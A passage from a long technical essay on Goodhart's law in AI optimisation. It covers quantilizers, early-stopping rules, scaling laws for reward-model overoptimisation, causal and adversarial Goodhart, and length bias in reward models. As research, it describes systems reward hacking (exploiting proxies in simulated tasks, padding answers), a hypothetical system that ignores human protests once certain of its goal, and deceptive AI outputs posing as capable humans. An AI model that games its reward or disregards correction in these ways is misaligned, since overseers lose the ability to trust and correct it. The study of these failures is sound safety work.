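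His reason is that the candidates assign similar values to familiar plans, which the evidence covers, but different values to strange ones. There are far more strange plans, and their estimated values vary more, so the plan with the highest average is probably a strange one. Some candidates may rate that plan as terrible without lowering its average enough to rule it out. Another commenter argued that when the candidates differ like this, the system should ask people before acting. Demski agreed that it would ask, but only for as long as asking was worthwhile. After that it would optimise hard over whatever candidates the evidence could not separate.

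Demski pointed out that a system could use a rule other than averaging. It could raise each candidate's value to the power of that candidate's probability, then multiply the results. With linear returns and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it would maximise x^0.6 · (1 − x)^0.4 and divide the resources 60 to 40, whereas averaging gives everything to the likelier goal. Under this rule it is never worth reducing any candidate to zero. Demski expected the rule to have its own problems. He also saw promise in quantilizers, which choose at random among good options, partly because randomising helps against adversaries.

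### Uncertainty about a wrongly defined target

Armstrong's construction process makes the right goal a candidate by definition, but people may get the definition wrong. Yudkowsky's argument in Arbital's entry starts from this possibility. Call the formally defined target T. The system does not know T exactly, and its current estimate of T serves as the proxy M. The error then has two parts:

M − G = (M − T) + (T − G).

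Learning shrinks the first part because the system gathers evidence about T, but it doesn't change the second part, T − G, which is fixed by the definition.

Early on, the system's uncertainty about T may protect people from the second part. Yudkowsky imagines developers who define the target by reference to human brains. An early system knows little about brains, so it treats what people do and say as evidence, and heeds a warning not to kill the cat. A later system examines a brain in detail and resolves its uncertainty. The best action under the definition turns out to be giving people heroin. Their shouts to stop give the system no new information about T, so it carries on. The definition was equally wrong at both stages, but at first the system was too unsure of T to act on the error.

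A calibrated forecaster of T has the same weakness. Its forecasts of T may be perfect even at the extremes, and the regulator could confirm this with any amount of testing against T.

Developers could instead choose a target about which the system can never become certain. Yudkowsky objects that if no evidence bears on the target, human protests don't either, so the system ignores them from the start. Developers could also make the system risk-averse over a very broad range of possible goals, but a range broad enough to cover every error in the definition may stop it from acting at all. He expects that developers would then turn off the risk aversion in cases that look safe, and the system would find the flaws in their description of "safe".

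## Guarantees from limiting optimisation

The coach who knew nothing about faulty timers lost little when he chose from ten runners, but lost everything when he chose from 100,000. If he can't correct his model, he can still limit how hard he searches. The proofs for several proposals that limit search don't require a correct model of the extremes. They do require other knowledge, for example that a certain way of acting is safe, or that the proxy is within a certain distance of the goal.

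### Drawing from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI presented in 2015 as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. The regulator starts from a trusted distribution D of actions, such as those competent people take in the same position. It ranks these actions by proxy value and draws one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities under D. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates D. As q approaches zero, it approaches a maximiser that can choose only actions with nonzero probability under D.

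The quantilizer takes an action a from the top fraction with probability Q(a) = D(a)/q, and never takes the others. An action on the boundary gets somewhat less than D(a)/q. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. Let h(a) be the harm an action does, which can be anything that is never negative. Then

E_Q[h] = Σ Q(a) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · h(a) = E_D[h] / q.

If the trusted distribution does an expected harm of 0.001 and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.1.

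The regulator doesn't need to know which actions are harmful or why. The inequality holds for every h, including one an opponent chooses after seeing the ranking. The opponent would put all the harm in the top fraction, and the quantilizer would then do exactly 1/q times as much harm as D.

Suppose the coach picks a runner at random from the fastest 1% instead of taking the fastest. One timer in 1,000 is faulty, so if we count a faulty timing as a harm of 1, the average harm across all the runners is 0.001.

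| Fraction q | Upper bound on the share of faulty timings | Actual share | Expected ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.5% | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 5% | 1.8 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 48% | 1.3 |
| 0.0001 | no limit | nearly 100% | 0.0 |

These figures hold for any large pool. With q = 0.01, the quantilizing coach gets 1.8 without knowing that timers can be faulty. A coach who knows how often they fail and chooses from 100,000 runners gets 2.7. But the best q depends on how common the faults are, so to choose it well the quantilizing coach still has to know roughly how much harm D does.

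Taking the best of n independent draws from D has a similar guarantee. An action a can be selected only if it is among the draws, which happens with probability at most n · D(a), so the expected harm from the best of 100 draws is at most 100 times that from a single draw.

A strategy that makes some action t times as likely as D does may do t times the harm, because all the harm may lie in that action. Taylor also proved that, among strategies that never exceed a given t, the quantilizer gets the highest proxy value. *When to use quantilization* points out that an agent that maximises a weighted sum of proxy value and similarity to D settles on a single action, even though it seems cautious. If there are very many possible actions, D gives each one a tiny probability, so this agent's t is enormous. A KL penalty can fail in a similar way when rewards are heavy-tailed.

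The limit also answers an old objection to agents that aim only for a good enough result, that they might build a maximiser to get it. The probability that a quantilizer does this is at most 1/q times the probability under D, so it is low if people hardly ever build maximisers.

### When the proxy can also underrate

The proof requires harm that is never negative. The error X can be negative, and then the guarantee changes. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the goal as the proxy plus a hidden reward, which in our terms is −X. He assumes that people's demonstrations make up for what the proxy leaves out, so that X averages at most k under D. If the proxy never underrates an action, the bound becomes

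E_Q[G] ≥ E_Q[M] − k/q.

A smaller q raises the first term but also increases the possible loss. Suppose the proxy is standard normal under D and k is 0.01. The guaranteed goal value then peaks at about 1.9, when the regulator draws from the top 2.5%, and falls below −6 if it draws from the top 0.1%.

Now suppose the proxy may underrate actions by up to 1, while k is 0.001 and q is 0.01. The possible loss rises from 0.1 to 99.1. In the worst case, the proxy underrates 99% of actions by 1, and its errors average just 0.001 under D. But the quantilizer samples only from the top 1%, where the proxy overrates every action by 99.1.

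Carey worked out which strategy has the best guarantee under different assumptions about the error.

| What the regulator knows about X | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Never below −c | Quantilizing | E_Q[M] − k/q − (1 − q)c/q |
| Never above c | Maximising the proxy or imitating D | max M − c, or E_D[M] − k |
| No limit in either direction | Imitating D | E_D[M] − k |

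Carey's theorem implies that the quantilizer's guarantee holds even if the proxy can overrate an action without limit, as long as the average overrating under D is small. It also implies that unlimited underrating removes the guarantee. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* wrote, contrary to the theorem, that the guarantee disappears if overrating is unlimited.

The sprinters' normal errors have no limit in either direction, so on this analysis the coach should not select at all, although we know that selecting by score is safe for him. The analysis is pessimistic because it allows any relation between error and ability. The coach can recover a guarantee if he also knows how much the scores overrate runners on average, counting underrated runners as zero. That average is 0.4 for standard normal errors, so the expected error of the runners in the top thousandth is at most 0.4/0.001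 = 400. With a correct model, he could calculate that their expected error is only 2.4.

*When to use quantilization* treats the case without limits as the right one for a fully general, autonomous system, because its actions could have vast consequences, good or bad. Quantilizers would then suit only narrower tasks, where doing somewhat better than a person is enough and the system does not make large unseen benefits rarer.

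Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks whose proxies reward the wrong behaviour. A car in a valley should reach a finishing line but earns reward for being far to the right. A hopping robot should travel forwards but earns reward for leaning forwards. A pinball player should score without trapping the ball between two bumpers, which earns points indefinitely. People supplied between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations per task, and neural networks learned to imitate the demonstrations with the highest proxy values.

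Agents that maximised the proxy exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them on the true goal. The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and in pinball. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The networks only approximated the top fraction, so the results don't contradict the theorem, but the results give little reason to prefer quantilizing to imitation.

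### Repeated choices and the source of trust

MIRI's summary also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Each decision can make an action up to 1/q times as likely, so T decisions can make a particular sequence of actions up to (1/q)^T times as likely. Suppose a human trader takes a risky position on one day in ten, independently each day, and ten such days in a row would ruin the firm. The chance that the trader does this over any given ten days is one in ten billion. If the proxy ranks the risky positions highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses afresh each day takes one every day and is certain to ruin the firm after ten days.

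The guarantee weakens much more slowly if the harms add up. Ten decisions with an expected harm of at most 0.1 each have a total expected harm of at most 1. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions by treating the unknown harm as a penalty at each step. This setting generalises repeated games with independent harms. A regulator could instead draw a whole ten-day plan from the top tenth of the plans people make. The ruinous plan would then be at most ten times as likely as under D, but the regulator would need a trusted distribution over whole plans.

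Nobody can write down a trusted distribution of human actions, so *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes training a language model on human text, asking it how a good person would carry out a task, generating many answers and keeping the best. The model might imitate someone who only believes they are good. A developer who wants better results can ask for an unusually capable person or lower q, but either change moves the system away from the ordinary behaviour that made D trustworthy. The rarer outputs might include those of a deceptive AI posing as a capable human. The post also considers the method inefficient for what it achieves, since drawing from the top hundredth requires generating about a hundred answers for each one used.

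A commenter replied that the main danger is a training distribution that was never safe. The quantilizer's bound does not protect against this, because it only limits harm to a multiple of the harm under D.

### What a correlation guarantees

Developers say a system is reward hacking when it exploits flaws in its proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a new definition of reward hacking and a way to reduce it. We can use a short argument to work out what a correlation under D can guarantee.

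Measure goal and proxy so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under D, and let their correlation be r, with r above zero. We can then write M = rG + √(1 − r²) · W, where W has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with G under D. If the regulator moves from D to another distribution Q,

E_Q[G] = (E_Q[M] − √(1 − r²) · E_Q[W]) / r.

The regulator can observe the average proxy but not the average of W. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits that average to √χ², where χ² = Σ (Q(a) − D(a))² / D(a) measures how far Q has moved from D. So

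E_Q[G] ≥ (E_Q[M] − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

For a quantilizer, χ² is 1/q − 1. If r is 0.9 and the proxy is normal under D, drawing from the top fifth guarantees a goal value of at least 0.59. The guarantee is 0.50 for the top tenth and −1.9 for the top hundredth. If goal and proxy were jointly normal, the actual goal value for the top hundredth would be 2.4. A high correlation therefore justifies mild selection whatever the shape of the tails, but stronger selection requires further knowledge.

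The regulator can estimate r by sampling from D and measuring the goal, but rare errors make this estimate unreliable. The faulty timers produce one wild timing in 1,000, and these errors contribute most of the variance in score, lowering its correlation with ability to 0.29. A sample of 200 runners usually contains no faulty timing and so gives an estimate of about 0.71.

### Stopping when the proxy slows down

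A regulator can also maximise the proxy step by step and stop before the goal declines. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a rule for when to stop. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Its policy determines how often it takes each action in each state. These frequencies, with later steps counting for less, are the coordinates of a point that represents the policy. The points for all possible policies form a convex region with flat sides. A policy's expected reward is a linear function of its point, so each reward function corresponds to a direction, and maximising the reward means moving as far as possible in that direction within the region.

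Suppose a walker wants to go north-west but follows a compass that points north. In open ground, each metre walked north takes them 0.71 metres further north-west. Then they reach a wall that runs 60 degrees east of north. Following the wall still takes them half a metre north for each metre walked, but this direction is 105 degrees away from north-west, so each metre now loses 0.26 metres of north-west progress. The walker gets closer to the goal until the wall and further from it afterwards, although the compass is wrong by the same 45 degrees throughout.

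The stopping rule needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's. If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction, its angle with the goal's direction can be as large as φ + θ, so the step might lower the goal once φ exceeds 90° − θ. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, so the regulator should stop when this gain falls below sin θ times its value in open ground. The walker knows θ = 45°, so the limit is 0.71. Northward progress drops to 0.5 at the wall, and the walker stops there.

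The walker might have wanted to go north-east, in which case following the wall would have helped. The rule gives up this gain to protect against every goal within the angle θ. If the proxy's rate of improvement only decreases, as it does when training follows the steepest path, the stopping point has the best worst-case outcome of any point along the path.

The researchers tested the rule in small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random environments with up to 512 states. They picked two reward functions at random, used one as the goal, and created proxies by mixing it with the other in varying proportions. In 19.3% of the runs, the goal's value fell from an earlier peak as optimisation pressure increased. This figure depends on how they mixed the proxies, so it isn't an estimate of how often real training goes wrong. Early stopping always prevented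 the fall, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment.

If θ is larger than the true angle, the regulator stops too soon but stays safe. If θ is smaller, the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule. A regulator could estimate the angle by having experts judge the goal directly, or from the amount of data behind a learned proxy. The goal must also be a function of the same states and actions as the proxy. If people care about something that the description of the states omits, the angle between the two functions cannot account for it.

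### The curves of overoptimisation

Developers of language models have mostly found out by experiment how far they can optimise against a reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used the scores of a "gold standard" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the goal. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They could then optimise a proxy as far as they liked and measure the gold score at every stage.

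They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. They measured the distance from the original model as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted these curves to the gold score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

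Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly it diminishes. Under the first curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. That extrapolation is smaller than it sounds, because the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so sixty times as many answers increase d only from 2.4 to 3.2.

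Gold scores rose higher and fell more slowly when the reward model was larger or trained on more data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but didn't overoptimise more, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence from the original model than best-of-n did for the same effect, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation pressure between the two methods.

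Gao and colleagues point out that regressional Goodhart with independent normal noise can't explain the curves, because the gold score would then never fall. Either the errors weren't normally distributed, or they depended on the gold score, or another type of Goodhart effect was at work. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that the errors depended on the gold score.

In these experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. It made the gold score settle sooner but didn't improve the best score at a given KL distance, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their training settings. In later tests by Zhang and colleagues, however, the form of the penalty did matter when rewards were heavy-tailed.

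The curves are empirical fits to a particular set of GPT-3 models and are not guaranteed to hold for other systems. A developer using them to decide when to stop must know α and β, and can only learn them by measuring the goal during optimisation. In practice, human judgements or a better reward model replace the gold scores, so the curve leaves out any part of the goal that these fail to measure.

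### A proxy that is useful only to a weak optimiser

Recent theoretical work suggests that very capable systems may need a limit on optimisation, whatever proxy the designer writes down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy defined on outcomes. The paper compares a robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless, with a supremely capable robot that pursues a random objective and rearranges the world into something nobody wants. It calls an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes.

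They then ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. Let p be the probability that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome, averaged over environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. Let v be the safety threshold, and u a value slightly above what an agent with a random objective achieves. The proxy must contain at least

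(1/p) · KL(B(v), B(u))

bits of information, where B(x) is a coin that lands heads with probability x. The KL term grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p reflects the need for alternatives, since any safe outcome that the designer specifies will probably be out of reach.

How demanding this is depends on p, v and u, and nobody knows their values. If p is one in a million, v is 0.5 and u is 0.001, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, the size of a small file. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes per outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. With v at 0.5, a single terabyte requires a u with trillions of zeros after the decimal point.

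The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad tells the designer nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a version in which outcomes form known groups of equal value. They argue that grouping wouldn't help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments, but this is doubtful for broad groups. If "the lights stay on" is one group and a capable agent can nearly always achieve it, p is close to 1 and the designer needs far less information.

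Their other main result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent with limited power. The agent starts from a distribution P₀ over the best policies someone could choose without any information, and maximises λ times the expected proxy minus the KL divergence from P₀, where λ is the optimisation pressure. However few bits the designer can convey, there is some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero for which the agent does better than P₀. The only condition is that the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in value. Combined with the first theorem, this means the same proxy can help a limited agent and lead an unlimited one to catastrophe.

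The railway junction example from Cross and colleagues shows how this can happen. The junction has four states, and the proxy's only error is to rate a collision as the best of them. Suppose the starting policy causes a collision 1% of the time and picks each of the other three states equally often.

| Pressure λ | Expected goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.16 |
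| 100 | 0.00 |

For small λ, the gain is approximately λ times the covariance of the goal and the proxy under the starting distribution. Slight pressure therefore helps whenever this covariance is positive, which is a much weaker requirement than having a correct model. But the theorem guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists. If the starting policy picks all four states equally often, the covariance is slightly negative, and any amount of pressure on the same proxy makes the outcome worse.

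The theorem also does not give the designer a value for λ. To find the peak near 9, the designer needs either the true values of the four states, which would make the proxy unnecessary, or a series of trials at increasing pressure. The trains collide in 1% of trials at the start, 6% at λ = 9 and 18% at λ = 20.

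## Causal Goodhart: acting on the proxy instead of selecting on it

So far the sprinting coach has only chosen among runners, so his model only had to describe them as they were. Even if that model is complete and correct, he can't use it to predict what will happen if he tries to improve his runners by raising their scores. Keeping the increases small doesn't help either, because the problem is how he raises the scores, not how extreme they become.

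### Seeing a score and setting one

Suppose the coach judges sprinting ability G by a jumping test with score M, and leg strength Z raises both. Let Z be standard normal, with

G = Z + e_G and M = Z + e_M,

where e_G and e_M are independent noise terms, also standard normal. G and M then each have variance 2, and their covariance is 1, so E[G | M = m] = m/2. Athletes who score 4 have an expected ability of 2, because a high score is evidence of strong legs.

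Now the coach takes an athlete at random, puts a springboard under him and adjusts it until he scores 4. The athlete's expected ability is 0, the average for everybody, because the score no longer depends on leg strength and so is no longer evidence of it.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(G | M = m) is the distribution of G among cases where M happens to equal m, and P(G | do(M = m)) is its distribution when somebody sets M to m. To calculate the second, we write an equation for each variable in terms of its direct causes, replace the equation for M with the constant m, and leave the other equations alone. Here, setting M does not affect G = Z + e_G, so E[G | do(M = 4)] = 0, although E[G | M = 4] = 2.

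The coach could also train the athlete until Z = 4. The jumping score and ability would then both average 4. A score of about 4 can therefore go with an expected ability of 0, 2 or 4, depending on how it came about.

More data on scores and abilities would not help him, because all the processes in the table give G and M the same joint normal distribution, with the variances and covariance above.

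| Process | Expected ability if the coach observes M = 4 | Expected ability if he sets M to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Jumping well makes people fast: G = M/2 + noise | 2 | 2 |
| Being fast makes people jump well: M = G/2 + noise | 2 | 0 |
| Leg strength causes both | 2 | 0 |
| Leg strength causes both, but jumping harms sprinting: G = 1.5Z − 0.25M + noise | 2 | −1 |

### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three kinds of causal Goodhart by where the regulator intervenes. Agents pursuing their own goals can intervene in the same three places.

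Pupils' scores on two tests are correlated, partly because both depend on general test-taking skill. If a teacher trains this skill, the scores will probably be less correlated afterwards. The same happens if the coach brings every athlete's leg strength to 4. Ability rises to 4 on average, but the remaining differences in jumping are only noise, so picking the best jumpers afterwards gains him nothing. If the training only reduces the variance of leg strength to a quarter, the correlation between score and ability falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that the overall outcome need not be worse. The danger is that the regulator continues to select or intervene based on the old relation.

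The goal may affect the proxy through an intermediary. For example, learning determines what pupils write in an exam, which determines their marks. If the teacher dictates the answers, marks go up, learning stays the same, and the two become independent.

The teacher can also change the marks directly. If she changes only some of them, the marks remain partly informative, but mostly in the middle of the range. Suppose a springboard adds 4 points to the scores of a random tenth of the athletes. The correlation between score and ability falls only from 0.5 to 0.38. But 96% of the athletes who now score 4 or more used the springboard, and the expected ability of athletes scoring that high falls from 2.2 to 0.6.

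Manheim and Garrabrant also give an example in which the regulator isn't trying to raise the proxy. A planner uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, and builds so many in one area that they slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the planner may have perfectly understood the relationship that held before the windmills were built. But a planner with a full causal model would also have known that the windmills would slow the wind.

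### Wrong about causes, right about selection

All four processes in the table give an expected ability of 2 for an athlete who is observed to score 4. A coach who wrongly believes that jumping makes people fast will therefore select the same athletes, and forecast the same ability, as one who knows about leg strength. His mistake makes no difference until he tries to change the scores.

A mistaken causal picture can still harm selection if it leads the regulator to use the wrong distribution. Manheim and Garrabrant list several such mistakes, and each produces a regressional or an extremal failure:

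- If the regulator overlooks an intermediary between goal and metric, the metric contains more noise than expected, which makes the regressional effect worse.
- If the regulator overlooks another cause of the metric, the effect is again regressional as long as that cause varies in the way the assumed error does. If it varies differently, or acts in a nonlinear way, the failure is extremal.
- If the regulator overlooks a shared cause, the metric can become useless in a group where that cause is constant. Among athletes with identical leg strength, jumping and sprinting are uncorrelated in our example. A coach who recruits from an academy that admits only one level of leg strength learns nothing from the jumping test. This resembles extremal Goodhart, because he is applying a relation outside the population where he observed it.

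This is why Garrabrant can test for causal Goodhart by sampling. If the coach tests athletes until one scores at least 4, instead of using the springboard, that athlete's expected ability is 2.2 and the failure disappears.

The test suggests selecting instead of intervening, but selection requires a longer search. Only about one athlete in 430 scores 4 or more, whereas a springboard produces that score with any athlete. Selection is also limited to scores that occur naturally, so a coach who wants a better team than he could recruit has to intervene.

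### What a causal model must add

The guarantee for a known correct model extends to interventions if the model predicts their effects correctly. A coach with the right causal model predicts an ability of 0 for the springboard and 4 for the strength training, so the coach chooses the training.

Sometimes a regulator can get these forecasts from observations alone. If leg strength is the only shared cause of jumping and sprinting, and the coach has measured it, he can use

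E[G | do(M = m)] = Σ P(Z = z) · E[G | M = m, Z = z],

with an integral in place of the sum when Z is continuous. Among athletes of leg strength z, expected ability is z whatever they scored in the jumping test. Averaging z over all the athletes gives 0, which is correct.

But the formula assumes that leg strength causes jumping and not the reverse, which even perfect data on all three variables cannot confirm. Suppose instead that jumping builds leg strength, which makes people faster. Let M be normal with variance 2, let Z be M/2 plus noise of variance 1/2, and let G be Z plus noise of variance 1. The three variables then have the same joint distribution as before, but setting M to 4 now raises both average leg strength and average ability to 2. A coach who applied the formula would still calculate 0 and wrongly conclude that jumping practice is useless.

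A randomised experiment avoids this problem. The coach raises the scores of randomly chosen athletes and measures their sprinting ability afterwards. To do this, he must be able to observe the goal and try the intervention on a few people first. The result applies only to the intervention he tried. He would learn nothing about strength training from an experiment with springboards, although both raise the same score.

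### Manheim's case for mixed metrics

A regulator who doesn't know the causal structure might optimise several metrics at once, as David Manheim argued in a comment on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. In his view, causal Goodhart arises when people who are unsure about causes pick a metric that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. If they instead use a weighted mixture of metrics, or choose one at random, some of the weight will probably fall on a metric that is causally connected to the goal and that nobody can game. Even a moderate weight on that metric could prevent much of the damage.

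Manheim's example is an AI system whose designers believe that human happiness consists entirely of endorphins. The system might fill the universe with drugged rats. If the designers give half the weight to a second measure that requires a different way of producing happiness, the best solutions for that measure will probably also involve plenty of endorphins, so the system will prefer them. Manheim conceded that this goal may be too wrong for adding a second measure to fix.

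Demski replied that averaging does not by itself push a system to satisfy both goals, as the case of linear returns showed. If paperclips and staples are equally likely to be the goal, an object that serves as both might have to be larger than either. The system would then do better to fill the universe with whichever of the two takes fewer resources to make.

Manheim accepted this as basically right, but thought uncertainty about causes was different. Acting on the true cause of a goal tends to raise all the metrics that correlate with it, while raising one of those metrics doesn't affect the cause.

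A small calculation supports both of them. Suppose the coach has an hour to spend on each athlete and wants to raise the average score on k tests. Strength training raises every score by 1 point. A trick such as the springboard raises one score by r points, which raises the average by r/k. The trick is better only if r exceeds k, so it must add more than 1 point when there is one test and more than 5 when there are five. Mixing metrics therefore helps when they share a cause with the goal and each needs its own trick, but paperclips and staples have no such shared cause.

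Mixing also fails if one trick works on every metric. If a springy floor raises all five scores by r, the average also rises by r, so the coach is no better protected than with one test. Developers of language models face this problem when they combine several reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) cites a study by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that such ensembles reduce the exploitation of errors but do not eliminate it, because the models often share errors.

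### Answer length in reward models

Answer length is the best-known candidate for a spurious feature in reward models. Thorough answers are often long, so people comparing answers may prefer the longer one for good reason. A reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward length itself, and a language model trained on that reward can then pad its answers.

By Garrabrant's test, padding is a causal failure if a developer notices that long answers score well and instructs the model to write more. Padding can also result from selection alone. In best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues used in their experiments, nobody alters an answer. If padded answers are already among the n and the reward model overrates them, selection will favour them, and the failure is regressional or extremal. In both cases it matters whether the reward model responds to length itself or only to features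 that accompany it.

A correlation between reward and length doesn't show whether making an answer longer would raise its reward. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates how the reward would change if one attribute of an answer changed and nothing else did. A language model rewrites the answer, for instance to make it longer, and then rewrites the result to reverse the change. Rewriting also has side effects, such as correcting spelling mistakes, so *RATE* compares the two rewrites, which both have corrected spelling, instead of comparing the first rewrite with the original.

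Reber and colleagues tested the double rewrite by adding spelling mistakes to film reviews that begin with a vowel. The first letter should not affect the reward, but comparing averages and comparing originals with single rewrites both showed a false effect, which grew with the number of mistakes. The double rewrite gave an effect near zero. When they applied it to leading reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than the averages had suggested, and they conclude that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. Their proof assumes that the side effects of rewriting do not depend on its direction. That assumption is doubtful for length, because shortening an answer may remove facts that lengthening it again does not restore.

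More recent measurements suggest that the direction of the bias varies between models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They had a language model expand correct answers from about 171 words to about 477, then checked how often each reward model preferred each version to an incorrect answer of about 184 words. An unbiased model would prefer both versions equally often. The oldest model did no better than chance with the short correct answers but usually preferred the long ones to the incorrect answers. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one.

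In one of these newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, reward still correlated with length on a general benchmark (0.267). A developer relying on this correlation would conclude that the model rewards padding, and might add a length penalty to a model that already penalises length. The comparison is inexact because the correlation and the experiment come from different sets of questions, and the long answers were single rewrites. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that existing reward models gave markedly lower rewards to longer mathematical answers, though it compared different answers, not two versions of the same answer.

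The question may be a shared cause of answer length and reward, because some questions call for long answers and also attract high rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, re-examined a published correction that removes the overall trend of reward with length. The correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward across all questions from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, all four of the newer reward models ended up with a negative correlation, and in three of them it was larger in size than before the correction. The correlation within a question matters when a developer uses a reward model to pick the best of several answers to it.

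### What happened when developers penalised length

Lamparth and colleagues also trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on a reward that subtracted a fixed amount for every token. They ran the training four times at each of three settings, one with no penalty.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
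| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions, though not on multiple-choice questions. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, so the penalty was the cause. Lamparth and colleagues explain that expressions of doubt take up words, so a length penalty discourages them, and that reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. They call this "reward bias substitution". The experiment used one small language model and one reward model, so the size of the effect may differ with other models.

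Lamparth and colleagues point out that length also contributes to quality directly, by making an answer more complete, and is linked to quality through hedging and flattery. A length penalty acts on all of these at once. To separate them, developers would need to know how changing length alone affects an answer's true quality. Comparisons between answers do not identify this effect, however many people supply them, unless developers intervene on length or make strong assumptions about which variables are independent.

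People usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of test answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can always distinguish a correction that worked from one that shifted the problem to another feature or made the answers worse, even if the score uses the true quality of every test answer. In their proof, they keep the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same, and produce all three outcomes by varying only the language model at the start of training.

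They recommend applying the corrected reward, in training or in best-of-n sampling, and then measuring the resulting answers, including features the correction did not target. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with all the evidence this check requires. Even a correction that passes may have shifted the problem to a feature nobody measured.

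## Adversarial Goodhart: agents who respond to the proxy

In every failure so far, only the coach or the developer was making choices. How the coach used the scores did not affect the runners' abilities or the errors in their scores, unless he changed the runners himself. Now suppose the runners know that a high score brings a place in the team. Some will practise the test instead of sprinting, and some will run only when the wind is behind them. The errors in their scores then depend on how the coach uses the scores.

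The earlier guarantees all assumed that something stays fixed, such as the tail of the error, the trusted distribution that a quantilizer draws from, or the angle between proxy and goal. When people respond to the rule, each rule leads to a different distribution, and a regulator can at most know in advance which distribution each rule will produce.

### An agent who has already selected

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator selects states with a high M = G + X, as before. But an agent with its own goal, A, has already narrowed the states to those with a high A · X. The agent doesn't alter the states, and it doesn't care about X for its own sake.

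Suppose a players' agent decides which clients to put on the coach's list. Each client pays a commission that is one unit above or below the average (A = 1 or −1), with equal probability. The score overstates ability by 1 (X = 1) for a quarter of the clients, understates it by 1 (X = −1) for another quarter, and is exact (X = 0) for the rest. Ability is standard normal, and ability, A and X are independent. The players' agent lists only clients for whom A · X = 1, which means high payers whose scores overstate their ability and low payers whose scores understate it. The coach then admits everyone on the list who scores at least 2.

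| Among the clients admitted | Coach sees all clients | Coach sees the agent's list |
|---|---|---|
| Average ability | 1.72 | 1.54 |
| Average commission, relative to all clients | 0 | 0.98 |

The errors and commissions on the list both average zero, so an audit of the whole list would find no bias. The coach's threshold creates the bias by removing nearly all the low payers. The players' agent gains nothing from the list until the coach selects from it, which is why Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls this kind of choice "purely parasitic".

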